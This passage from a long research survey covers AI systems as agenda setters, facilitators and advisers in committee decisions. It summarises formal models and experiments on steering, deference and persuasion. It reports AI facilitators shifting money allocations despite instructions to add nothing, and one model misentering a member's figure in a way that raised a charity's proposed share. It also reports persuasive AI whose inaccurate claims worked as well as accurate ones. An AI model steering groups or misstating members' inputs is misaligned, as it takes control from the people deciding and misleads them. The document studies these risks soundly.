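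The setter can skip the intermediate steps and propose w in the first round. The proposal would beat z by two votes to one, because the voters expect to end up with x if they reject it. The minutes would then record an ordinary majority for w over z, although no voter would have chosen w if those had been the only two options.

### What manipulability requires

The theorem depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A decision is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer to it. Given enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy from any default if and only if the decision is manipulable. With a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's ranking, one round fewer than the number of options is enough. The logic also applies to rules other than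 simple majority, and to meetings that end as soon as a proposal passes.

A small change in preferences can break the condition. If voter 1 preferred x to w and nothing else changed, x would beat w by two votes to one. The setter could still reach x but could not get beyond it, however many rounds there were. On a short list of separate options, the setter's power therefore depends on the voters' particular preferences.

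Decisions about a single quantity also limit the setter. Suppose a committee must decide how much to spend on a hall, and will spend nothing if it cannot agree. The middle member wants to spend £100,000 and the setter wants £300,000. If members care only about how close the figure is to their own ideal, the middle member will prefer anything below £200,000 to nothing. The setter can propose a figure just under that but cannot then push it higher. The setter can therefore move the result well away from what the middle member wanted, but cannot dictate it.

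In the standard model, where people judge a policy by its distance from their ideal, manipulability almost always holds once a policy has three or more dimensions. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the article, points out that this is true even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something far away. The setter can also make a simple decision manipulable by bundling it with other issues, including ones everyone thought were settled.

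The setter's task is easier still when the members are dividing money. Suppose that three members are due to get £100,000 each. The setter proposes to take the third member's share and give the other two an extra pound each, and they agree. Next the setter takes the second member's share and gives the first and third another pound each. In the last round the setter takes the first member's share and gives the second and third a pound each. After three votes, each won by two to one, the setter has all but £3 of the £300,000. Short-sighted members would fall for this, but Ali and colleagues prove that far-sighted ones cannot prevent it either. When the members are dividing something like money, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority.

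These conditions suggest that AI tools are most worrying when they draft and redraft a whole budget, with dozens of lines and something in it for everybody, because that is the setting where, under the theorem, a setter has the most power. A system has limited room to steer the result if it only proposes a single figure for the committee to accept or reject.

### Deadlines and the right to reconsider

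Starting from z, the setter in the three-voter example gets y with one round, x with two and w with three, doing better with each added round. But if the voters can keep reconsidering forever, the setter gets only y.

This comes from models by Diermeier and Fong (2011) and by Anesi and Seidmann (2014), which Ali and colleagues compare with their own. In the version they work through, the process has no final round and ends only when the setter proposes to keep the current default or loses a vote. Suppose the default is y and the setter proposes x. The voters know that the setter would then replace x with w, so accepting x means accepting w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x and keep y.

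With a deadline, the setter could offer x in the last round and nobody could change it afterwards. Voter 3 gave in because of that threat, which is not credible without a last round. Having no deadline still protects voters only partly, since y is the policy that voter 1 likes least. But Ali and colleagues show that, for a finite list of options, an unlimited process never gives the setter a better result than a single round. A setter does best with several rounds and a fixed end, and so has a reason to invent a deadline, perhaps by declaring a crisis.

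This matters for reversibility, because a right to reconsider a decision "until 31 December" leaves the agenda setter's power intact. When the group is dividing money, the setter keeps that power if everyone learns of the deadline three rounds ahead. Ali and colleagues think such deadlines are common, because a legislature cannot keep negotiating this year's budget next year. Carrying out a decision has much the same effect as a deadline, as when the town has built the playground.

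The models also assume that only the setter can make proposals during reconsideration. An unlimited right to reconsider is worth more if members can reintroduce options themselves.

### How far this carries over to AI

In Ali and colleagues' model, the agenda setter has a fixed ranking of every policy. Some AI systems may not. If a system's ranking changes with the order of its inputs, it will push a committee toward different policies in different rounds, and the committee will not reliably end up at any one of them. But a system can have a fixed ranking without having anything like a desire. For example, a system that always marks options down for uncertain running costs has a stable ranking, at least on that point. If the system follows the instructions of a chair or a supplier, the ranking that matters is the chair's or supplier's.

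The setter does not need to plan ahead, either. In the simplest version of the theorem, the setter treats every round as the last and proposes whichever policy they like best among those that would pass. A drafting tool could do the same if someone built it to suggest the highest-scoring version that the members are likely to approve, and then ran it again after each vote.

The assumption that only one party can make proposals is harder to carry over, because members of real committees can usually move their own motions. If one of the three voters could propose z after w had won, z would win by three votes to none. But when the right to propose changes hands, the outcome depends heavily on who has it last. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), cited by Ali and colleagues, found that the final proposer is effectively the dictator in a model of pork-barrel politics, where legislators trade local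 benefits. Members who can make motions only at the start of a meeting may therefore gain little from that right.

Some designs for AI mediators have a single source of proposals. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models a process with one mediator throughout. In its simplest form, members vote for a compromise if it is closer to their own ideal than the alternative, and a further setting makes them more altruistic. This mediator is supposed to look for agreement, whereas Ali and colleagues' setter pursues the outcome it prefers. But several compromises could often win approval, and the design has to determine which one the mediator proposes. If that choice is always biased in the same direction, the mediator starts to resemble an agenda setter.

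Ali and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone's preferences, as they state in slides on their article. Committee members rarely know that much about one another, and they may know even less about what an AI system favours. Without that knowledge they cannot work backwards from the last round, which leaves them closer to McKelvey's short-sighted voters. The system would also have to guess members' preferences, but if it had read every member's comments, it might guess better than a human chair. Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for partly sophisticated voters will depend on their kind of sophistication.

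The theorem also applies better to repeated drafting than to a single shortlist, and the clerk's AI system offered its three options only once. If a setter makes one proposal and the voters take it or leave it, the setter can get only something that a majority prefers to the default. A full list of the forty proposals would have solved the residents' problem, but it would not help Ali and colleagues' three voters, who lose control even though they know every option. They would need a motion from the floor, a binding pact or an unlimited right to reconsider.

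The theorem shows that people who vote freely on every proposal, and understand exactly what is going on, may still lose control of the decision. None of this is an estimate of how much influence AI systems have on real committees.

### Somebody always sets the agenda

Committees had agenda setters long before AI. Ali and colleagues discuss committee chairs and party leaders, and cite evidence that they gain from their position. Berry and Fowler found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy. Fouirnaies found that interest groups give larger campaign contributions to legislators with procedural authority. If a clerk or a chair would otherwise have drawn up the list, it seems unfair to describe an AI shortlist as a loss of human agency, because the members may never have had that agency.

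This objection is right about the comparison, as the roof meeting with its single quote suggests. Not every AI shortlist is a step towards Moon and Boudreaux's end state, since the chair's private judgement had the same formal power last year.

But the ways people restrain human agenda setters may not work on AI systems. Marginal Revolution's *The power of the agenda setter* (2023), a blog post on the theorem, raises the question of who becomes the agenda setter. Members often elect their chair, know roughly what the chair wants, and can choose somebody else next year. They may have had no say in which AI system the clerk uses or how the supplier changes it. This is a weakness of the arrangement more than of the technology, since a committee could vote on its ranking criteria as it votes on its chair, and many committees have unelected chairs too.

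*Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) gives a broader reply, arguing that scholars have let the study of agenda setting drift away from democratic theory and that the two should be brought together again. On this view, an agenda is more than a menu of final policy choices, and control over it partly determines how democratic a system is. The fact that somebody always sets the agenda is therefore a reason to ask who does it and on what terms. It doesn't excuse a human chair who abuses the position or an AI system that has the same effect.

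The number of towns using the same AI system also matters. Suppose that a hundred towns each receive a bequest and a proposal for a repair workshop. With a different clerk in each town, some would object to the uncertain running costs and others would not, so a few workshops would probably reach a ballot. If one opened and did well, the other towns could learn from it. If all hundred clerks used the same AI system with the same settings, the workshop might rank ninth everywhere and miss the ballot in every town. Each town would be little worse off than if it had a fussy clerk, but none could learn from a workshop elsewhere. The likelihood of this depends on how similar the systems and their instructions turn out to be, which the formal models cannot determine.

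## Group experiments in which AI runs the discussion

The formal models show how much power an agenda setter could have, but not how much influence an AI system has on a group of real people. Experiments can measure that influence. Participants in these experiments have mostly liked the AI system, but their approval is a poor guide to whether they shaped the result.

### Dividing real money among charities

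*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes two studies in which 879 participants divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Participants talked by text chat in groups of three. In each of three rounds, a group considered three of the charities. Each member privately proposed a percentage split, the group talked for five minutes, and each member then gave a final split. The average of the final splits became the group's decision. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more weight in the payout, so members had a reason to agree.

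Study 1 (204 people) compared three fast commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, using the same short prompt. Study 2 (675 people) is more informative because every group also did one round without a facilitator. In another round, a facilitator summarised the discussion. In the third, a "principles-based" facilitator looked for signs of trouble, such as a silent member or an agreement that nobody had justified. Both facilitators in Study 2 had instructions not to introduce their own ideas.

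| Study 2, average per round | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Principles-based facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in agreement (scale of 0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
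| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference to agreement. At least half of the unfacilitated rounds ended in complete agreement, which left little room for a facilitator to increase it. The result is therefore weak evidence about how facilitation affects groups whose members are in serious conflict.

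The facilitators affected where the money went. Members gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the principles-based facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, than in rounds without either. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33 points the charity would have received from an equal split among three charities. The sum of money was small. Each charity appeared in a third of the rounds and each facilitator ran a third of them, so if all rounds had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the charity about $65, or 1% of Study 2's $6,281. If an organisation used the same facilitator at every meeting, unfacilitated rounds would not dilute the effect.

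Parisi and colleagues planned their sample to detect changes in agreement, and they describe the steering analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators give eighteen comparisons, so about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is low enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It would still overstate the certainty if the test treated three people who had just talked to each other as independent. A repeat study that named this charity in advance would be much better evidence.

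Parisi and colleagues think the shifts occurred mainly because a facilitator that restates a member's unusual proposal can turn it into an anchor for everyone else. Nothing suggests that the facilitators were biased for or against charities for women. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied more.

The published transcripts make this plausible. In a Study 1 group with two animal charities and one for orphans, one member wanted to split the money 40/40/20, with the 20% going to the orphans. Another had divided it equally between the animal charities but was willing to change. The first member said the 50/50 split would be fine too. The facilitator then put 50/50/0 forward as the group's proposal and asked members one by one to confirm it. They agreed within three minutes of the start. The facilitator had also invited anyone to argue for a small share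 for the orphans, and the members seemed pleased with the result, so this was hardly manipulation. But the member who began at 40/40/20 might have stayed there if nobody had kept repeating 50/50/0.

Another Study 1 transcript comes closer to agenda control. Before anyone had written more than a greeting, GPT-5 mini offered three ready-made splits, and one member chose "option b". The model then kept averaging the members' figures and asking them to accept the result. In its last message, it entered one member's figure for a rainforest charity as 40% instead of the requested 20%, which raised the proposed share from 14% to 21%. Time ran out four seconds later. The short prompt in Study 1 called for an exact split and did not forbid suggestions, so a cautious organiser could have prevented some of this.

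When people explained why they preferred a facilitated round, they mentioned inclusivity 196 times, but Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The principles-based facilitator chose "invite quiet voices" as the remedy 252 times, yet the inequality in who spoke hardly changed. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than the three members together, and in Study 1 Gemini wrote more than four times as many.

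That name may be a little harsh. Counting messages doesn't measure whether others took up what a quiet member said, and a good summary could help with that. But participants' ratings right after each round don't show a gain either. They felt more heard without a facilitator, though only by a tiny margin.

Parisi and colleagues also conclude that participants reported greater trust in the process under the conditions in which facilitators steered. The evidence for trust is weaker than the evidence for steering, because none of the survey questions they list is about trust. They measured a preference for the facilitated rounds. They did not show that the groups whose allocations shifted most liked the facilitator most, but their results do show that approval and steering can occur together. The approval did not come mainly from people who didn't care about the money, since participants who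 said the allocation mattered to them were less likely to prefer a round without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32).

Neither study had a human facilitator, and one who summarised in the same way might have shifted the money just as much. Five minutes is also very short, and later models might behave differently.

### More facts, but no better decision

There is no correct way to divide money among charities, so the charity studies cannot show whether facilitation made decisions worse. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* used a "hidden profile" task, which has a best answer that a group can find only by pooling what its members know. Groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice on the full set of thirty facts, scoring 6 when each good fact added a point and each bad one subtracted a point, against 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio.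 But each member saw a selection of facts that made Myloria look best.

The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups to one of four conditions: no facilitator, a single message that encouraged sharing, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Groups with GPT-4o brought up an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, which may explain some of the difference.

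AI widened participation in the city task but not in the charity studies. Differences between the tasks could explain this. In the city task, the facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone was heard, the discussion lasted ten minutes instead of five, and a silent member held facts that the others needed.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. Of the groups with GPT-4o, 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those with no facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet if the GPT-4o groups had added up the facts they had mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. The groups' choices followed the facts about Myloria, the city they had favoured at the start, more closely than the facts about its rivals.

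Members rated their own influence over the decision about equally high in all four conditions, which is a reason for caution about treating the number of contributions as a measure of influence. Getting a quiet member to speak improves that member's chance of shaping the reasoning, but the others still have to use what that member says.

The human facilitators were ordinary recruits, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals, who charge roughly $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States. GPT-4o also counted the facts, and the choice of city had no consequences for anyone in the experiment.

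### How an AI mediator writes a group's statement

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind, works without any conversation between participants, whereas a facilitator tries to help them talk to one another. Groups using it had up to five members, and a round took about fifteen minutes. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who put reasoned discussion at the centre of democratic agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced it in the journal *Science*, and much later work on AI mediation builds on it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the method and assess what it still lacks.

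1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A "personalised reward model" predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the draft or drafts that members will see.
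5. The members rank the statements they receive, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each member writes a critique. The system uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to draft revised statements, and it selects among them in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The system uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Suppose five neighbours are discussing whether to close their street to cars. Draft A would close it, draft B would close it only on Sundays, and draft C would keep it open. The model predicts the order A, B, C for two neighbours, C, B, A for two others and B, A, C for the fifth. Draft B beats both A and C by three to two. The 2024 experiments used the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the draft that beats every other draft head to head, if there is one.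 B therefore wins, although only one neighbour is predicted to rank it first.

If the model wrongly predicts that the fifth neighbour prefers A to B, A beats each of the other drafts by three to two. If the neighbours see only the winner, the Sunday closure is dropped before they can vote on it. The design has some protection against this, because a critique could bring the idea back and members in the experiments ranked more than one statement. But it is still agenda control, and how safe it is depends on how well the system predicts the members' preferences.

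Tessler and colleagues recognise that the system's predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves, and they suggest letting members see and correct them. They also note that the system had no special mechanism for producing diverse drafts. If all 32 drafts were similar, a fair election among them would not help a member whose view appeared in none of them.

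The 5,734 participants in the 2024 experiments rated the AI statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those by human mediators. They preferred the AI statement in 56% of cases, where 50% would mean no preference, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position. Disagreement within groups fell after AI mediation but not after discussion without a mediator.

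To get closer to measuring influence, the researchers compared the text of the opinions with the text of the statements and estimated how much weight each side had received. After the first round, majority and minority opinions had weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. After the critiques, the minority had more than its share. Whether that is a fault depends on the statement's purpose, because one meant for everyone may have to concede most to the people most likely to reject it. An organiser can learn more from this kind of audit than from a satisfaction survey. Members also said in surveys that they had affected the outcome most of the time, and the text analysis gives some reason to believe them.

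Small groups of paid volunteers had little reason to cheat. But if minorities gain influence by criticising, a member with a real stake in the outcome might learn to exaggerate objections. Tessler and colleagues say the method assumes sincere input. They also worry that a statement for thousands of people could be too bland to be useful, or rest on opinions nobody expressed, and that no human could easily check it.

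As a remedy, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results into one. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would make checking easier. But a view held by one person in ten could have one supporter at every table and disappear from all hundred statements before the mediator combined any of them.

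*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the 2024 paper, accepts the paper's statistics but emphasises the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues similarly concede that people who never meet may agree on a text without building the trust needed to carry it out. Whether that matters for large public decisions remains open. They think the system's statements should be proposals for people to revise or reject, never binding policy.

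### What its advocates hope to gain

Tessler and colleagues open their argument with the US rules for allocating donated kidneys. In a process that took twenty years, patients, doctors and advocates debated how to weigh age, urgency and fairness, and the algorithm they arrived at won wide praise. AI appeals to its supporters because it might make that sort of discussion quick and cheap enough for ordinary decisions.

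The political scientist James Fishkin describes a democratic "trilemma" in which it is hard to count everyone equally, involve as many people as possible and have them think carefully about the issues, all at the same time. Elections offer equality and mass participation, and citizens' assemblies offer equality and careful discussion. Online forums can offer mass discussion, but loud or organised groups tend to dominate them.

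Enríquez and colleagues think AI can ease the conflict. A chatbot can ask people for their reasons before they post, software can group thousands of contributions, and automated moderation can keep a discussion civil. Adding a participant then takes some computing time instead of a facilitator's time. They argue that this would mainly benefit people whom public meetings tend to exclude, including shift workers, working parents and people who speak the local language less well. They add that deliberation makes people better informed and more willing to accept a decision they did not want.

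Some of the evidence Enríquez and colleagues present suggests that AI can improve a discussion without telling people what to think. In a study they cite by Argyle and colleagues, suggested rephrasings made political conversations more respectful and did not shift anyone's policy views. In an experiment by Enríquez, a chatbot that only asked people to explain their arguments made extreme positions less common, and users felt as much in control as those in the other conditions. Enríquez and colleagues say that such tools can work in well-designed settings, not that they already work reliably everywhere. They would make AI help optional and have it present several options instead of a single recommendation.

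The hidden-profile study supports part of this case, since AI got more people to contribute than the human facilitators did, at a tiny fraction of a professional's fee. The charity studies suggest that a system which only summarises can still influence the participants' conclusions. The summarising facilitator was instructed to add nothing, and the Global Fund for Women still received less. The case is most convincing where people would otherwise have no organised discussion, provided that somebody checks whether the AI is steering the outcomes.

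### Accepting a decision that went the other way

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could strengthen it. Their 181 participants, all living in the United States, voted on three proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The study divided them into four groups, which had an AI interview, an interactive display, both or neither. Those who had the interview spoke with an AI for 45 minutes before voting, about their lives and opinions. The display placed other people along a line according to their predicted support for a proposal and let the user hear recordings of their experiences.

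Every participant then saw a simulated decision that went against their own vote. For those who saw the display, the researchers chose profiles whose average predicted support matched the simulated result. A supporter of the higher minimum wage saw profiles that mostly opposed it, and an opponent saw the reverse.

The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77, which are large effects. It also raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34 standard deviations, but that result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). People did not change their minds about the policies, but they seem to have accepted the outcome more readily because they could hear why somebody might want it.

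The interview alone made people feel more heard but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by 0.71 among people who had not given an interview but, the estimates imply, by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process took the loss harder.

Trust rose even though no participant could have changed any of these decisions, because each result was the opposite of that person's vote. One participant who had seen the display said they had doubted whether the vote percentages were real, but that hearing their own recording had eased those doubts. The recordings were real, but the researchers had selected the crowd to fit the result. A participant who had neither the interview nor the display called the process "some bull", which was correct as a judgement of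 their own influence.

The researchers had a good reason to make everyone lose, since they wanted to study losing voters. In an honest process, the same display could give losing voters real reasons and a true picture of their neighbours. But an organiser who wanted acceptance without giving up control could also use it, by choosing which neighbours people hear. Because the study had no winners and did not test the parts of the display separately, it cannot show whether the voices, the chart of support or the extra information accounted for most of the effect.

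### People who have not tried it

Surveys of the wider public are less encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports that respondents were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be of lower quality. This "AI penalty" was largest among people sceptical about AI's role in society. Interest in politics and enjoyment of thinking also predicted willingness to take part, but material resources did not matter as expected.

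Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that this contradicts the favourable ratings in the Habermas Machine experiments. Inexperience could explain part of the difference, because most people asked to join such a discussion will never have seen one and might like it if they tried it. Selection could also explain part of it, because the favourable ratings come only from people who had already agreed to take part. In the charity studies, participants averaged 3.6 out of 5 on a question about whether they had used AI for things like writing messages or settling conflicts, so many of them were used to it.

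A town's survey of attendees could be misleading if some residents avoid meetings run by AI. Suppose 60 of 100 invited residents would come to a meeting with a human facilitator, but only 45 would come to one with an AI facilitator. If 40 of those 45 liked the meeting, the town could report 89% approval without surveying the 15 residents who would have come if the facilitator were human. Those 15 would probably be the residents most sceptical of AI, so their absence would be a particular problem if the meeting was about AI.

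### What approval says about influence

Approval matters in practice because a decision can be hard to carry out if the people on the losing side reject it. Complaints are also useful. Participants in the charity studies asked the facilitators to interrupt less, and organisers could act on that request without knowing anything about steering.

But participants' approval reflects their experience of the discussion, and they cannot make the comparison needed to judge influence. A member of a charity group knows whether the facilitator was polite and whether it mentioned her idea, but she doesn't know what her group would have given the Global Fund for Women without the facilitator. She has little more evidence than an outsider about whether different input would have changed the outcome, which is one of the six questions that separate substantive from nominal participation.

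People are also poor at noticing bias in their favour. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which participants saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally slanted in opposite directions. High ratings for neutrality, like those for the Habermas Machine, may therefore partly reflect agreement with what the system wrote. Developers often train language models on people's preferences, and Parisi and colleagues warn that this may reward AI facilitators for seeming effective without improving what groups decide.

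An experiment could test whether people's ratings of their own influence reflect the influence they had. Researchers could let a vote settle the decision in half of the groups and fix the decision in advance in the other half, with equal numbers of people on the losing side in each. They would then ask everyone how much influence they had. If the answers were the same in both halves, the survey question would be useless as a measure of influence. If people whose votes counted gave higher ratings, organisers would have some reason to rely on the question.

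## Experiments and usage records on deference to AI advice

A group can keep AI out of its discussion and still consult it as an adviser. The members read its recommendation, think it over and decide for themselves. If they nearly always choose what it recommended, they may be deferring to it or recognising good advice, and the minutes would not show which.

### How a recommendation becomes the decision

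Suppose five volunteers award small grants for a charity. An AI system scores each of sixty applications out of 100, and the volunteers may change any score. They could still keep the system's scores for several reasons.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a computer's output too much weight and to stop looking for evidence against it. A volunteer who sees a score of 35 may read the application only for weaknesses that would explain the score. Anchoring, in which a first number pulls later estimates towards it, can affect even a volunteer who distrusts the score. Someone who would have given 70 without seeing a score might raise the 35 to 50 and believe they had judged independently. Parisi and colleagues suspected a similar effect when AI facilitators restated one member's way of splitting the money.

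Conformity means adjusting an answer to match other people's. It is informational when people assume the others are probably right, and normative when they want to avoid the consequences of standing out. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes Solomon Asch's experiment, in which participants did an easy visual task after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer. On average, they gave that answer too in 37% of trials.

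Lack of time can produce the same result without any bias. Reviewing sixty applications at ten minutes each takes ten hours. A volunteer with two hours has two minutes for each and will probably accept most of the scores, whatever she thinks of the system. More time would help her, but it wouldn't remove the effect of anchoring on a score.

### Agreement among several AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people decide better with several AI advisers than with one. Their 348 participants, recruited in Japan, each judged 50 short profiles. Depending on the task, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read the advice and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 35 of the 50 cases, and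 GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

In the main study, 260 people had one, three or five advisers. In two of the tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task. The other 88 participants had three advisers with names, faces and a conversational tone, which made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

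Agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table covers cases where the majority of a three-adviser panel disagreed with the participant's first answer.

| Task | Panel | Switched to the panel's answer | Switched when the panel was right | Kept own answer when the panel was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 44% | 46% | 60% |
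| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 28% | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 63% | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 35% | 37% | 65% |

The last two columns measure how well people chose when to rely on the advice. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% in both, while someone who always deferred would score 100% in the first and 0% in the second. In every task, unanimity raised the first score and lowered the second. People followed a unanimous panel more often whether it was right or wrong, so they had not become better at telling good advice from bad.

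Deferring to the three advisers when they all agreed still made participants more accurate about reoffending and dating, but not about incomes. When all three contradicted a correct answer about income, participants gave it up about four times in five. Tsuchiya and Baba think accuracy on incomes had little room to improve, because participants had already been right about most of the incomes on which the advisers agreed.

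Treating agreement as evidence is reasonable if the advisers make independent mistakes. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right about 93% of the time when they all agree, but a two-to-one majority is right only 70% of the time. But the advisers in this study had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their mistakes probably overlapped. A committee that consults three assistants built on one underlying model may be getting one opinion three times. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that creating an "artificial majority" with copies of an AI system would be far easier than recruiting human advisers.

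With five advisers, a single dissenter cut the rate of switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. Advice from these four-to-one panels still improved accuracy. When the panel split three to two, participants became less confident and the advice no longer improved accuracy.

The study is less clear about why people followed the majority. Some participants said they felt they had to go along with it, while others said they were simply counting votes. The link between feeling pressure and switching was statistically significant in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance. Participants worked alone and answered before seeing any advice, so the results don't measure anchoring in people who see the recommendation first, as the grant volunteers do.

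### Moral questions and private answers

People might defer to AI more on tasks with a correct answer than on moral questions. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues at a neuroscience laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank gave 165 people eighteen moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. The others heard answers from six people on a video call, from an "AI" that gave only its choice, or from an "AI" that added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In twelve of the dilemmas, these answers went against generally accepted moral norms. The six people were actors, and the AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice.

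Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced participants about as much as the six people did, and that the AI that gave none influenced them less. What participants said aloud differed from what they wrote on a private form in 56% of answers in the human group, but in only 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that gave none.

If this result holds up, a secret ballot would protect members from pressure by colleagues, since those who merely go along can vote differently in private. It would do little about an AI system's arguments, because members who have been convinced by an argument will vote the same way in private too.

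The comparison of influence needs more caution, because the paper describes its measure of conformity in two inconsistent ways. One counts how often participants agreed with the scripted answers. The other measures how far participants' answers were from "predicted" answers taken from the control group, and treats a small distance as high conformity. But the control group had not heard the scripted answers, so a small distance should indicate little influence. The difference between spoken and written answers doesn't depend on this measure.

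The experiment also varied both the source of the advice and whether it included arguments, since the reasoning AI gave arguments and the six people gave only answers. A person offering the same arguments might have been just as convincing. Changing one's mind after hearing a reason is also not obviously a loss of agency. One participant said that the AI had made a position clearer and that the decision was still entirely their own. Venerina and colleagues suggest that such changes of mind may last beyond the conversation, but they did not test this.

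### Persuasion by volume

An AI system might persuade people because its arguments are better or because it produces more of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second explanation. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders who had strong incentives to win, including cash prizes of up to £1,000. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

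Random crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did. The best performers from a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points more, and elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, moved it by 8.3. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

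Speed and length explained much of the gap. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Because the limit changed length, delay and the number of claims together, this result doesn't prove that making fewer claims made the AI less persuasive. But among the human persuaders, too, the number of claims predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of words.

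In these conversations, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). A committee member in the same position would have trouble doing better, because checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take 74 minutes, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or less.

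The effect extended to money in the fourth experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues told their systems to persuade, which most committees would not do with an adviser, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This decline is fairly reassuring about lasting changes in public opinion, but less so about a committee that votes the same evening, when the effect is near its peak and the decision may stand for years.

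### Groups and an artificial dissenter

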